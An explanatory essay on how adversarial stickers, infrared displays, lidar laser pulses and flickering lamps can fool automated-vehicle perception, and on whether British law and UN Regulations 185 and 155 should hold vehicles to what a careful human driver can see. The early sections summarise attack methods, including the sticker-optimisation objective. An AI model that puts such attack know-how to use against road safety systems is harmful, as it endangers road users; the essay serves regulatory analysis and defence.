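# The careful and competent human driver as a standard for how easily automated vehicle perception may be fooled

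## How automated vehicles see, how they are fooled, and why people are the comparison

An automated vehicle relies on a perception system, the sensors and software that work out what is on the road around it. British law and new United Nations rules measure such vehicles against a careful and competent human driver, a higher standard than the average driver. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in a pattern meant to pass for graffiti. Such a driver would still read it as a stop sign, but the image-recognition program that the team had built labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in photographs from all 15 combinations of distance and angle tested, and in 84.8% of the video frames sampled from a phone mounted on a moving car.

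The experiment tested a small research model, not an automated car. The model classified 17 common American signs and got 91% of its ordinary test images right. The team had full access to its inner workings and cropped the images by hand, so the model never had to find the sign in the street. With rougher, partly random cropping, it still gave the label they were aiming for about 70% of the time. The experiment showed that a machine can misread a sign that a person reads correctly, even in good light and at close range, but not that a car would run a stop sign as a result.

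### What the sensors measure

A camera records the brightness and colour of the light arriving from each direction as a grid of numbers called pixels. It is the only one of the main sensors that captures lane paint, the colour of a traffic light or the words on a sign in any detail. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to measure the distance to whatever they hit. Thousands of these measurements make a "point cloud", a three-dimensional sketch of the surroundings. Radar does something similar with radio waves and also measures how fast an object is moving. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys these sensors and notes that cameras perform worse in poor light and bad weather, that lidar works well in the dark but can degrade in heavy rain, fog or snow, and that radar works in nearly all conditions but gives a coarser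 picture.

Manufacturers disagree about which sensors a car needs. Gupta and Passerone list 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no lidar for Tesla's current system. The robotaxi company Waymo (2024) uses 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars in its sixth-generation system, and in February 2026 Waymo (2026) announced the start of fully autonomous operations with it. A Waymo vice-president told Fortune (2025) that lidar and radar are "an additional safety net". After more than 200 million miles of driving, Waymo (2026) says that cameras alone are not enough for safe autonomy at scale, though it has some interest in that conclusion because it has paid for the other sensors.

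The choice of sensors complicates any comparison with people. A driver has nothing like lidar or radar, so a vehicle with these sensors may detect a pedestrian in the dark whom the driver would miss. But the extra sensors also give the vehicle more ways to go wrong, because somebody can feed them false signals. They are also of limited help with traffic signs. Lidar can confirm that a flat plate stands on a post, but the system that reads the plate relies on cameras, as Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) explain in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*.

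### From pixels to a stop sign

Gupta and Passerone divide perception into four stages. First, the sensors take measurements. Software then cleans and synchronises the data and, in many vehicles, fuses data from different sensors. Next, trained networks and hand-written rules detect objects, classify them, track them and predict where they will go. Finally, the system passes a list of objects, each with a position, a velocity and a label, to the software that plans the car's movements. When fusion happens matters for security. If the system merges camera and lidar data early, a disturbance in one stream can affect the combined data. If it first interprets each sensor's data separately, it can check one result against another, but it may lose some of the benefit of analysing all the data together.

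The networks in the third stage are long chains of arithmetic with adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers run labelled images through the network, measure how far its output is from the right label, shift the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this many times. The trained network gives each possible label a score for an image, and the label with the highest score is its output. A network that labels a single cropped picture, like the one in the sticker experiment, is a classifier. A car also needs a detector, which has to find the objects in a whole street scene before labelling them.

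No one writes a rule telling the network that a stop sign is red, has eight sides and carries a particular word. Training favours whatever patterns separate the labels in the training images, and these may differ from the patterns that people use. People seem to rely heavily on the word. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), 121 people viewed a variety of sign images, and 68% identified one artificial image as a stop sign when it contained the text "STOP". A sticker that leaves the word legible should matter little to a driver who relies on it, but it may greatly affect the output of a network that has learned to weigh patches of colour and contrast across the whole plate.

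An attacker who knows the weights can exploit this by running the training procedure on the image instead of the network. In the simplest version that Eykholt and colleagues give, the attacker looks for the change δ to an image x that minimises

λ‖δ‖ + J(f(x + δ), y\*)

Here f is the network and y\* is the wrong label the attacker wants. J measures how far the network's output is from that label, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and λ sets the weight of the penalty on size. The search therefore favours a small change with a large effect. To make the result work on a real sign, the team averaged J over many images with different distances, angles and lighting. They also confined the change to patches shaped like graffiti and penalised colours a printer cannot reproduce.

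The stickers sometimes fooled the network only narrowly. From five feet away and at an angle of 45 degrees, it gave "Speed Limit 45" a score of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31. A pattern that fools one network also may not fool another. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), researchers drove a test vehicle towards a printed stop sign altered with a pattern they had tuned only against the object detector. At 25 and 20 metres the detector missed the sign, but a second network, which outlines the pixels belonging to each object, found it in the same images. The images therefore still contained enough information to find the sign, and the failure lay in how the detector used it.

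*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, cites several works that found altered signs harmless to detectors, which are more common in vehicles than classifiers. Wang and colleagues later rebuilt three published methods for hiding signs, including the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues, and tested them on four production car models from 2023 and 2024. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect. The other two each hid the stop sign from the same car model in all three runs, and one of them used the sticker method.

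Memory may be part of the explanation. Once three of the four car models had detected a sign, they kept it in memory until the car passed the spot, even when the researchers had taken the sign away a minute earlier. To hide a sign from such a car, the stickers have to work at every moment when the car might detect it. If, for illustration, the car had ten independent chances to detect the sign and the stickers had a 90% chance of defeating each one, they would defeat all ten only about 35% of the time. Memory makes it easier to fool the car into detecting a sign that is not there, since a single false detection is enough. An error by the network therefore does not always lead to an error by the car, and results from research models can overstate the danger. They can also understate it, since both attacks that succeeded on the one vulnerable car did better there than their inventors had reported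 on unfamiliar research models.

### Attacks, corruptions and what a person can see

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a scene or a sensor signal, chosen to make the perception system err. The stickers are an example. A corruption is a degradation of an image, such as blur, noise or frost, that nobody chose in order to cause an error. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) altered pictures of cars in eight ways, including these three and changes of brightness. People can easily find the car in their examples, but ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, failed on three of the eight. The team picked these examples as illustrations, so they don't give a failure rate, but they do show that a machine can fail to recognize a plainly visible car without an attack.

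Natural conditions and attacks can also occur together on the road. Gupta and Passerone treat rain, fog and poor light as conditions that can strengthen or mask an attack, not as attacks themselves. These conditions differ from attacks because they produce bad input without anyone looking for the network's weak points.

Researchers tend to define an attack by reference to a human observer. The 2025 study with 121 participants describes adversarial attacks as a discrepancy between the label a person would give and what the machine perceives. If somebody paints a stop sign solid grey, the car will probably miss it, but so will human drivers, and the police would treat it as vandalism. The stickers are interesting because people still read the sign correctly. It therefore makes sense to sort attacks by what a person at the roadside would notice.

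Some attacks are in plain view but would look harmless to a driver. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots* (University of Florida, 2026) describes how black and white stripes can make a vehicle misjudge how far away an obstacle is.

Other attacks are too faint or too brief for a person to notice. Gupta and Passerone describe one that uses light-emitting diodes. Many cameras record an image row by row, so a lamp that flickers fast enough leaves stripes across the picture, while the eye sees steady light. Faint changes are harder to use on a real road. Eykholt and colleagues point out that changes to a digital image can be almost imperceptible, but a change to a physical object has to be strong enough for the camera to pick up.

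The remaining attacks use signals that humans cannot sense. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), researchers placed an infrared display in front of a real stop sign. Some cameras detect infrared light that human eyes cannot see, so a driver would see the sign without the pattern. Other attacks use laser pulses to create false points in a lidar's measurements.

An invisible attack is one that a person looking at the scene cannot see because it is too faint, too brief or outside human senses. Some attacks are harder to classify. Gupta and Passerone mention patches of reflective material that are hard to spot by day but light up in a car's headlights at night, so whether a person could see them depends on when and from where the person looks.

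### The proposal and three responses to it

The proposal is that a scene should fool the perception system only if it would also fool a careful and competent driver. Hu and colleagues put forward the research version, in which a change to an image that doesn't affect a person's decision should not affect the machine's either. They argue that these systems take over tasks people normally perform, so the systems should at least cope with what people cope with. Their experiments dealt with image corruptions, however, so applying the principle to deliberate attacks goes beyond what they tested.

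The containment requirement combines an interpretation of the legal standard with a proposal from research; the law itself does not state it. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to frame safety principles with the aim that authorised vehicles at least match the "level of safety" of careful and competent human drivers, but it does not mention perception or deception. None of the ten draft principles in the British government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out what may or may not fool a vehicle. Other interpretations are possible. A weaker one, rate parity, would require only that a vehicle make no more mistakes overall than the driver, even if its mistakes were quite different. This fits the phrase "level of safety" at least as well.

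One response is that the containment requirement is about right. Road signs, markings and signals are designed for people to see, and a machine's failure to detect what any careful driver would have seen is hard to excuse.

Another objection is that the requirement is too weak. Careful drivers fail to see pedestrians on unlit roads, and the requirement would allow a vehicle the same failure even if its lidar could have prevented it. Some respondents to the government's 2025 call for evidence already thought the careful and competent standard was too low for automated vehicles in general, given what the vehicles can do.

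The third response is that the standard is too strong, mainly because of invisible attacks. Infrared light never causes a human driver to misread a stop sign, so the standard allows the vehicle no errors under an infrared attack, however skilled or well equipped the attacker. Engineers may be unable to meet that requirement, or to show that they have met it. Someone could consistently call the standard both too weak and too strong, since the first complaint is about scenes in which people fail and the second is about attacks that don't affect people.

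## What British and UN rules require, and where deliberate deception falls

### The self-driving test

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires a vehicle to pass the self-driving test in section 1 before it can be authorised, and does not apply the standard of the careful and competent driver to the vehicle directly. The developer must intend the vehicle to travel with nobody controlling it or watching the road ready to step in, and the vehicle must be able to do so "safely and legally". Safely means to "an acceptably safe standard", and legally means with "an acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic infraction. The Transport Secretary judges both for the places and conditions in which the vehicle will drive, so a vehicle could pass for a motorway in daylight and fail for a city street at night.

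Section 2 introduces the human standard. It requires the minister to prepare a Statement of Safety Principles with the aim that authorised vehicles should reach a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful and competent drivers, and that British roads should be safer with these vehicles than without them. When the minister later judges whether a particular vehicle can drive safely, he or she must have "particular regard" to the Statement. The human standard therefore applies to any one vehicle only indirectly, through two steps that each leave room for judgement. In the *Explanatory Notes* (2024) to the Act, the government describes the standard as a "safety ambition".

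Rate parity fits section 2 well, because a level of safety is an overall measure that a fleet could meet despite strange mistakes in some scenes. The containment requirement has more support in section 44, under which a vehicle commits a traffic infraction if it does anything that would be an offence had a person been in control. Anyone applying this definition must assume that nobody can prove anything about that imaginary person's state of mind.

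For many offences, such as driving past a stop sign, only the vehicle's movements matter. But under section 3ZA of the Road Traffic Act 1988, people drive carelessly if their driving falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver, and a court must consider the circumstances of which such a driver "could be expected to be aware". Suppose an automated vehicle hits a pedestrian whom its cameras failed to register. The vehicle has probably committed an infraction if a careful driver would have seen the pedestrian in time, but probably not if the pedestrian wore black on an unlit lane and a careful driver would have missed them too.

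That is close to the containment requirement but covers less. It applies to what the vehicle does, not to perception errors that never affect the driving. It also doesn't forbid every infraction in advance, since a vehicle passes the self-driving test if the risk of infractions is acceptably low.

The Act continues to apply after authorisation. Section 38 requires the minister to monitor how authorised vehicles perform in general, including how far their performance is consistent with the Statement, and to publish a report every 12 months. Section 39 requires the minister to have arrangements for identifying incidents and investigating their causes. The company that answers for a vehicle, its "authorised self-driving entity", has general responsibility for ensuring that it still passes the test. If a sticker pattern that fooled one model of car became popular, that model might no longer pass,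 even unmodified, because conditions on the road had changed. The minister could then vary, suspend or withdraw its authorisation.

None of this was operating in May 2026, when the government's legislation website still marked Part 1 of the Act as not in force. The minister cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve a Statement. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gave the second half of 2027 as the target for the secondary legislation the scheme needs.

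### The three options of 2022

The standard goes back to a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend changes to the law. They considered three levels of safety:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver (option A)
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident (option B)
- safer overall than the average human driver (option C)

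Everyone who responded agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. The Commissions left that decision to politicians in their joint report of January 2022, *Automated vehicles*, and recommended that legislation require the Transport Secretary to publish a safety standard.

The options would treat a fooled camera differently. Option C depends on the number of collisions, so a car that was fooled by stickers every time could still pass if stickers were rare. Option B depends on blame. A driver who obeys a convincing fake road sign is hardly at fault for what follows, and it would be natural to excuse a machine that did the same. But Option B gives little guidance on a machine fooled by something no driver would notice, because there is no comparable human accident in which to assign fault. Option A can support either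 approach, since one can ask how often a careful driver crashes or what a careful driver would have done in the same scene.

Ministers chose option A. Later in 2022 the government proposed holding self-driving vehicles to the behaviour expected of competent and careful drivers, which 56% of respondents supported and 39% opposed. Parliament then made that level a minimum in the 2024 Act by including the words "or higher than".

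### The draft principles of June 2026

On 17 June 2026 the government published a draft Statement, with a consultation that ran until 9 September. In the consultation paper, also called *Automated vehicles*, it proposed to set the standard at equivalence with careful and competent drivers, and no higher, because nobody had supplied a measurable definition of a higher standard and the behaviours people suggested for it were often the same as those they suggested for the lower one. The government also reasoned that, since the new UN rules use the careful driver too, a stricter British rule would demand more of developers and delay vehicles that it expects to save lives.

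The government also pointed out that the average driver is a lower standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. As evidence that the technology can exceed that standard, it cited research by Waymo covering 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, which found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers would have had. These crash counts help show whether automated vehicles match human crash rates, but not whether a careful person would have avoided the crashes that still happened.

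The draft does not define a careful and competent driver. Participants in six workshops for the Department for Transport often found the phrase ambiguous but could easily describe how such a driver behaves. The government therefore based its principles on behaviours, grouped under vehicle control, hazards, traffic rules, other road users and road conditions. It reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles together will be as safe as such drivers.

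That reasoning is weakest for deliberate deception. An examiner who watches a car stop correctly at 50 ordinary stop signs has good evidence about how it handles ordinary signs, but very little about how it would handle one with stickers designed to exploit its network. A careful person who can read the clean sign can also read the stickered one, so a driving test can assume this ability. A network may misread the stickered sign, as Eykholt and colleagues showed with a research model.

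Four of the ten draft principles bear on perception. Under principle 1, vehicles should obey signs and road markings, which they can do only if they read them correctly. Under principle 3, they should "predict, detect, and respond to hazards proactively", including by taking timely action to avoid or minimise harm. Principle 3 does not mention what a person could have detected. A minister could therefore expect a vehicle with lidar to find a pedestrian in the dark whom a driver would miss, although the overall minimum in the draft is only equivalence with a careful and competent human driver.

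Under Principle 9, vehicles should operate only within the limits of their design, recognise those limits and have a strategy for when they may exceed them. This could help against some attacks. If camera and lidar data conflict about whether something is in the road, the vehicle can slow down as a precaution. In the sticker experiment, the network's score for the wrong label was sometimes highest by only a narrow margin, which software could treat as a warning. But the principle gives less protection against an attack that leads the system to give a wrong result with high confidence, because the vehicle then has no indication that it has reached a limit.

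Under Principle 10, any data about human drivers used for comparison should come from comparable locations and circumstances, and should sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired, not distracted and follow the traffic rules. For a test of perception, this seems to rule out excusing a machine's failure to see a sign by comparing it with drivers who were looking at their phones.

Some people suggested a numerical safety target for vehicles, such as having a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers or matching the safest few per cent of them. The government declined to set one. Showing with statistical confidence that vehicles had met such a target would take a large amount of driving, and early British deployments will be small. Safety also varies between types of road, some police forces have had trouble recording collisions reliably, and collision statistics arrive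 too late to help a minister decide on an authorisation.

These are good objections to a target for collisions, but they are much weaker against a numerical test of perception, in which an assessor compares the errors that people and machines make on the same altered scenes. This test would produce plenty of data before any vehicle reached the road. The government did not consider such a test in the consultation paper.

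It considered a principle on cyber resilience but left the subject to other rules. The paper refers readers to a separate call for evidence, *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework*, for its thinking on cyber security. There is a sensible case for this division, since protecting a vehicle's computers from intruders takes different expertise from judging its driving and must continue for as long as the vehicle is in use. But the draft Statement does not settle whether a stickered sign is a matter of cyber security or of driving.

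### UN Regulation No. 185

Britain will also rely on international rules for type approval, in which an authority certifies a type of vehicle before manufacturers can sell it. On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for a regulation on automated driving systems. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still called the text a draft. The countries that belong to the underlying agreement have six months from the notice to object. If no more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force at once, at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported that it would enter into force in roughly one month.

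The regulation contains the same human standard as the British Act, with the adjectives reversed. "As a general concept", an automated driving system must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". The British consultation paper quotes this clause to support its own choice of standard.

A manufacturer cannot prove that it meets the clause by passing a single set test. *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on the vehicle regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, reproduces the reports of officials' drafting meetings. In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the text relies more on three other requirements than on strict test methods and pass or fail criteria. The manufacturer must have a safety management system, meaning audited procedures for finding and controlling risks. It must write a safety case, a structured argument that supports each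 claim about the vehicle with evidence. It must also keep monitoring its vehicles and reporting on them after sale.

A manufacturer could use a safety case to take on the containment requirement voluntarily. It might claim that its car reads stop signs at least as reliably as a careful driver, and support the claim by testing the car against people on faded, dirty and stickered signs. Another might argue mainly from collision rates. The general clause about the human driver does not by itself rule out either argument.

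Officials have been drafting guidance on how to use the clause. On 31 May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed that manufacturers should explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver is and how they apply the idea, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). The same document summarises a fuller version that went to a meeting in Brussels in July. That version treats the driver as a "technology-neutral comparator" and describes two broad approaches.

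In a reference-driver approach, the manufacturer specifies a driver, for instance as a mathematical model with a certain reaction time, and shows that the vehicle does at least as well in the same situations. In a behaviour-based approach, the manufacturer sets out what careful drivers do and shows that the vehicle does it. Manufacturers may combine approaches, and authorities should not presume that any one is better. Manufacturers that use data about populations of drivers should take care in selecting, processing and interpreting it.

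The choice matters for perception because a tester applying the containment requirement has to know which scenes would fool the driver, and only a reference driver with specified eyesight and attention can supply that. A list of behaviours might include "stops at stop signs", but that doesn't settle how much of a sign somebody can cover before failing to stop becomes excusable. Because the proposed guidance accepts both approaches equally, it would allow manufacturers to meet the containment requirement but not oblige them to try.

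The guidance is not yet final. In September 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles sent a consolidated version to the World Forum, which is due to consider it in November and may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation and UN* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the document for the session of 16 to 20 November with the date 13 November.

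Governments have already identified further problems to work on. A British working paper of September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), identifies requirements in the regulation that have no matching provision on how to assess them. In October Japan raised end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does the whole driving task, from the camera images to the decision. Japan was concerned that people can see little of how such a model reaches its decisions, which makes it hard to trace the root cause of an accident.

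End-to-end systems are also hard to test against any rule about perception. The conventional design described earlier passes a list of labelled objects from one stage to the next, so a tester can check whether the stop sign is on the list. An end-to-end model need not produce such a list. The tester may have to infer from the car's movements whether it detected the sign, and a car can slow down at a junction for many reasons. A second phase of UN work, which covers end-to-end systems among other subjects, is due to begin with a meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026. Its draft amendments are due by January 2029.

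### Who answers for an altered stop sign?

Suppose somebody in an English town puts stickers on a stop sign, but people can still read it. An authorised automated vehicle misreads the sign, drives across the junction and seriously injures a cyclist. Nobody has broken into the vehicle's computers, and its cameras are working properly.

Under the Act, the vehicle has very likely committed a traffic infraction, because it drove past a valid stop sign and a person who did that would commit an offence. A lawyer might argue that the stickers made the sign invalid, but that is harder to argue if everyone can read it. An infraction is enough for the minister to suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The minister can also issue a fine, a redress notice, or a compliance notice, which could require the company to make its vehicles less likely to repeat the mistake. The sections that create these powers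 do not exempt a vehicle that somebody has tricked. The only exception to the notices and fines is for infractions caused wholly by a licensed operator's failure to follow its own rules.

The minister does not have to use any of these powers, though, and would presumably take the attack into account. A comparison with human drivers could help the minister decide how lenient to be. There is good reason for leniency towards the company if the sign would have fooled any careful driver, but much less if the attack used stickers that every driver would have ignored. The consultation paper raises the possibility of officials consulting the Statement of Safety Principles when deciding on sanctions, but the draft principles do not address how an attack should affect that decision.

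Whether the vehicle should have been authorised is a separate question. The self-driving test tolerates an acceptably low risk of infractions, and that risk depends on how common attacks are. Suppose one stop sign in a million carries stickers that always fool the vehicle. The vehicle would run one stop sign in a million for this reason, which a minister might well accept. The same vehicle would fail the containment requirement, because it errs on a sign that people read without difficulty. The two approaches differ most on attacks like this one, which are rare but reliable. The rate may not stay that low, because people can copy a pattern that works, and every vehicle with the same software may be vulnerable to it.

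#### As a cyber security failure

UN Regulation No. 155, in force since 2021, requires manufacturers to have a cyber security management system and to assess and reduce the risks to each vehicle type. It defines cyber security as the condition in which vehicles and their functions are protected from cyber threats to "electrical or electronic components". An annex lists threats manufacturers must consider. Most involve communication channels, servers, software updates or stored data, but one entry covers interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors.

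That entry seems to fit an attacker who fires laser pulses at a lidar to create false points, or who uses a flickering lamp to leave stripes across a camera's picture, because both feed signals into an electronic component. It fits a stickered sign badly, because the camera records the sign accurately and the error arises later, when the network interprets the picture. If the stickers counted as a threat because the network is a vehicle function, a muddy sign would also come close to being a cyber threat, and only the intention of the person who applied the mud would decide whether it was one.

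The infrared display described earlier falls somewhere in between, because it exploits a property of the camera but, like a sticker, does so by changing the scene in front of it. Different rules could therefore apply to two attacks with the same effect on the vehicle, depending on whether the attacker used infrared light or a sticker.

In September 2026 the working party approved a supplement to clarify the scope of Regulation No. 155. The scope clause of a UN vehicle regulation normally sets out which categories of vehicle it covers, so this change may not affect how the regulation applies to stickers. In October the Netherlands made a more relevant proposal for an "AI management system" alongside the existing systems for safety, cyber security and software updates. It would cover the data that developers use, how they build and check a model, and how they monitor it in operation. It would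 at least address the weaknesses of trained networks separately. But the proposal would work through a company's internal procedures and avoid test procedures for particular AI products, so it would not produce a pass or fail test against human vision either.

#### As a crime by the attacker

British criminal law is better suited to dealing with someone who uses stickers to deceive a vehicle. In England and Wales, section 132 of the Highways Act 1980 already makes it an offence to fix unauthorised marks to structures on a highway. Section 22A of the Road Traffic Act 1988 contains a more serious offence. It applies to people who intentionally, and without lawful authority or reasonable cause, put something on or over a road or interfere with a vehicle or with "traffic equipment", which includes signs. The danger must be obvious to a reasonable person.

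The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds an aggravated form of the section 22A offence, section 22B, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. It applies when somebody commits the section 22A offence and so causes an authorised automated vehicle to commit a traffic infraction that kills or seriously injures another person. Because section 22B requires an infraction by the vehicle, the attacker in the example could face this charge while the company faces a compliance notice.

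The requirement of obvious danger is difficult to apply here, because a reasonable person may see the stickered sign as a stop sign with some graffiti on it and not think it dangerous. The law partly addresses this by requiring a court to consider any circumstances the accused knew about. An engineer who designed the pattern to fool cars would therefore find it hard to argue that the danger wasn't obvious, but a teenager who copied it from the internet as decoration might have a real defence.

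The Act also widens the older offence of tampering with a vehicle's mechanism, which will include the equipment that controls an automated vehicle and any software in it. This would cover altering the network's weights, but not putting stickers on a roadside sign, because they touch nothing in or on the vehicle. Aiming a laser at a lidar might count as interfering with a vehicle under section 22A, but it is less clear whether it amounts to tampering with the mechanism.

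Section 22B does not extend to Scotland, where prosecutors would have to use other offences. It will also have no practical effect anywhere until there are authorised vehicles. Even then, the police must identify an attacker before the courts can punish them, and an infrared display leaves no mark on the sign once it is removed. The data recorder that the UN rules require in each vehicle might help, if it keeps enough of the camera images.

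#### Where a rule about perception could go

The division between these areas of law dates back at least to 2022, when the Law Commissions' report dealt with the safety standard in chapter 4, cyber security in chapter 6 as part of safety in use, and wrongful interference in chapter 12. Chapter 12 led to recommendations on tampering with vehicles and on a new aggravated offence, but to none under the heading of tampering with infrastructure. A sign that people read correctly and machines misread could fall under all three chapters, but nobody had the task of deciding how resistant a vehicle should be to such signs.

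Ministers could make that decision without a new Act of Parliament. Section 5 allows them to make regulations setting requirements that a vehicle must meet to gain or keep authorisation. They could use it to require tests on both altered signs and false sensor signals, however an attack is categorised elsewhere. Once Parliament has approved the first Statement of Safety Principles, ministers could also revise it by a quicker procedure, in which a revision takes effect after 40 days unless either House objects. Adding a sentence under principle 3 about hazards and signs that a careful driver would recognise would make the containment requirement part of every vehicle's assessment. However, the minister need only have particular regard to the principles, so it would be a consideration to weigh, whereas a requirement under section 5 would be a condition of authorisation.

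## The case for holding perception to what a careful driver can see

Highway engineers choose the size, colour and position of a stop sign so that a person in a moving car can read it in time. Other road users also depend on drivers' eyesight, as when someone steps onto a crossing in daylight, assuming that the approaching driver can see them. Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025), in *Being good (at driving)*, define good driving by how well it meets the expectations that road users have of one another, whether a person or a computer is driving. (Four of the seven authors work at Waymo.) The everyday case for the containment requirement is that nobody could allow for a vehicle that missed things people plainly see, because a pedestrian at the kerb cannot know which patterns confuse its software.

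### Containment and rate parity

Let H be the set of scenes that a careful and competent driver reads correctly, and M the set that the perception system reads correctly. The containment requirement is that H lies wholly inside M:

H ⊆ M

Rate parity compares only how often each of them errs:

P(the system errs) ≤ P(the driver errs)

Here P is the frequency among the scenes a vehicle normally encounters. Treating H as a fixed set is a simplification, because a driver may read a faded sign one day and miss it the next. A practical test therefore has to specify how reliably drivers must read a scene for it to belong to H.

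As an invented example, suppose a driver and a perception system pass the same 10,000 road signs. The driver misreads 200 of them, perhaps because of low sun or overhanging branches. The system reads all of those correctly but misreads 100 others, which the driver gets right. The system meets rate parity because it makes half as many mistakes, but it violates containment 100 times.

This system is hard to object to if nobody is trying to cause errors. It will probably keep misreading about one sign in a hundred, and if all misreadings are equally dangerous, the road becomes safer when the system replaces the driver. Much of the real evidence for automated vehicles also compares overall rates. Reason Foundation's *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) cites a study by Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re that covered 25.3 million miles and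 found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers.

An attacker can change the mix of scenes. Suppose someone works out what the 100 misread signs have in common and prints it on a sticker. The system will then misread any sign with the sticker, while drivers will still read it correctly. If a fraction *a* of all signs carries the sticker, the system's error rate is 0.01(1 − *a*) + *a* and the driver's is 0.02(1 − *a*). These are equal when *a* is 1/101, so attackers would have to alter almost 1% of all signs before the system became worse than the driver overall.

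A defender of rate parity can reasonably find that figure reassuring, since nobody is likely to put stickers on one sign in a hundred. But the figure covers the public as a whole, so it offers little reassurance to people who use the altered junction every day or to someone an attacker has targeted. The calculation also treats all misreadings as equally harmful, when an attacker would presumably choose the junctions where a misreading does the most damage.

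Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, raise a related worry about averages in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024). They point out that one cause, such as a faulty software update, a power cut or an overloaded phone network, can make many vehicles fail together when they all have the same computer driver. Such events may invalidate forecasts that treat failures as random and independent, and an attack on a whole fleet would too.

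Containment is equivalent to rate parity on every mix of scenes, including any an opponent might choose. If H lies inside M, the system errs no more often than the driver on any mix. If some scene lies in H but outside M, a mix made up only of that scene breaks rate parity.

But real attackers cannot choose freely. Some of the 100 misread signs might depend on the sun standing behind a particular tree, which nobody can arrange. The security argument therefore supports containment only for scenes that somebody could produce on purpose. A regulator who wanted containment for all scenes would need another reason.

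There are also standards in between. *Ten Times Safer*, an article in the newsletter Changing Lanes, proposes that a vehicle should be no worse than human drivers within any single operating domain, a set of conditions in which it is designed to drive. A company could not then use good results on motorways to hide bad ones on city streets. This standard would expose a system that was weak on wet nights, for example, but it would be less effective at exposing one that stickers on signs can fool, because an altered sign on a wet night is still one of thousands of signs in its group. Smaller groups make such failures easier to detect, and once each group is a single scene, the standard is the same as containment.

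### The right answer for an altered scene

A tester needs to know the right answer to say that a system has erred. The answer is easy for a clean stop sign but less obvious for an altered one, because a sign with enough paint on it is no longer a stop sign for any practical purpose. Supporters of the containment requirement use human perception to decide when that has happened, so "stop" remains the right answer as long as a careful driver can still read the sign.

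This works only if the truth comes from somewhere other than the driver's reading. If the driver's reading were correct by definition, the driver could never err and H would contain every scene. Hu and colleagues take the truth from the original picture's label in their correctness requirement. They use experiments with people to determine how far a picture can be altered before human performance drops, and the machine must still give the original label up to that point.

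They offer a second requirement, that the machine should give the same answer before and after a change that doesn't affect people's answers. Testing for this is cheaper because it needs no labels, but if this were the only requirement, a system that consistently mistook stop signs for give-way signs would pass.

Both of these formal requirements are weaker than the slogan "if a human can see it, so should your system", because they compare averages over many pictures. In an example from the paper, an image classifier correctly labels one of three original pictures and two of six copies with altered brightness. Its accuracy is one third in both cases, so it meets the correctness requirement. Under containment, any of the four misread copies that people could read would count as a failure. The team says it is concerned with typical cases, not rare, difficult ones. An average is a sensible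 measure for typical cases, but an attacker is interested in the exceptions.

Using human perception in this way also limits what engineers have to achieve, because the containment requirement does not apply where fog or darkness would defeat a careful driver. Existing regulation has a similar limit. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) explains that UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, refers to collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The regulation allows for the fact that an automated system can prevent only some of the collisions that a competent human driver could not. With such a limit, a manufacturer could conceivably meet the containment requirement in full, which would not be possible if the requirement were that nothing should ever fool the vehicle.

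### Judging the computer as a driver

Courts already compare drivers with an imagined careful person. Under section 2A of the Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is dangerous if it falls "far below" what one would expect of a competent and careful driver, and if the danger would be obvious to such a driver. In a presentation on the website of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, Balcombe argues that people should expect self-driving software, at the very least, never to drive recklessly, dangerously or carelessly. Courts make a similar comparison in civil negligence cases. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) quotes the classic English test, from an 1856 case, of what a prudent and reasonable person would have done.

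Widen and Koopman want American states to apply the same comparison to machines. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), they propose a new legal category of "computer driver", which would let an injured person bring an ordinary negligence claim against the manufacturer. The benchmark would be a reasonable driver rather than an average one (Koopman, 2023, *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*). Under the rules in Koopman and Widen's companion paper, *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, a court could find the computer driver negligent whenever its behaviour failed to "imitate or exceed" the care expected of an attentive and unimpaired human in similar circumstances.

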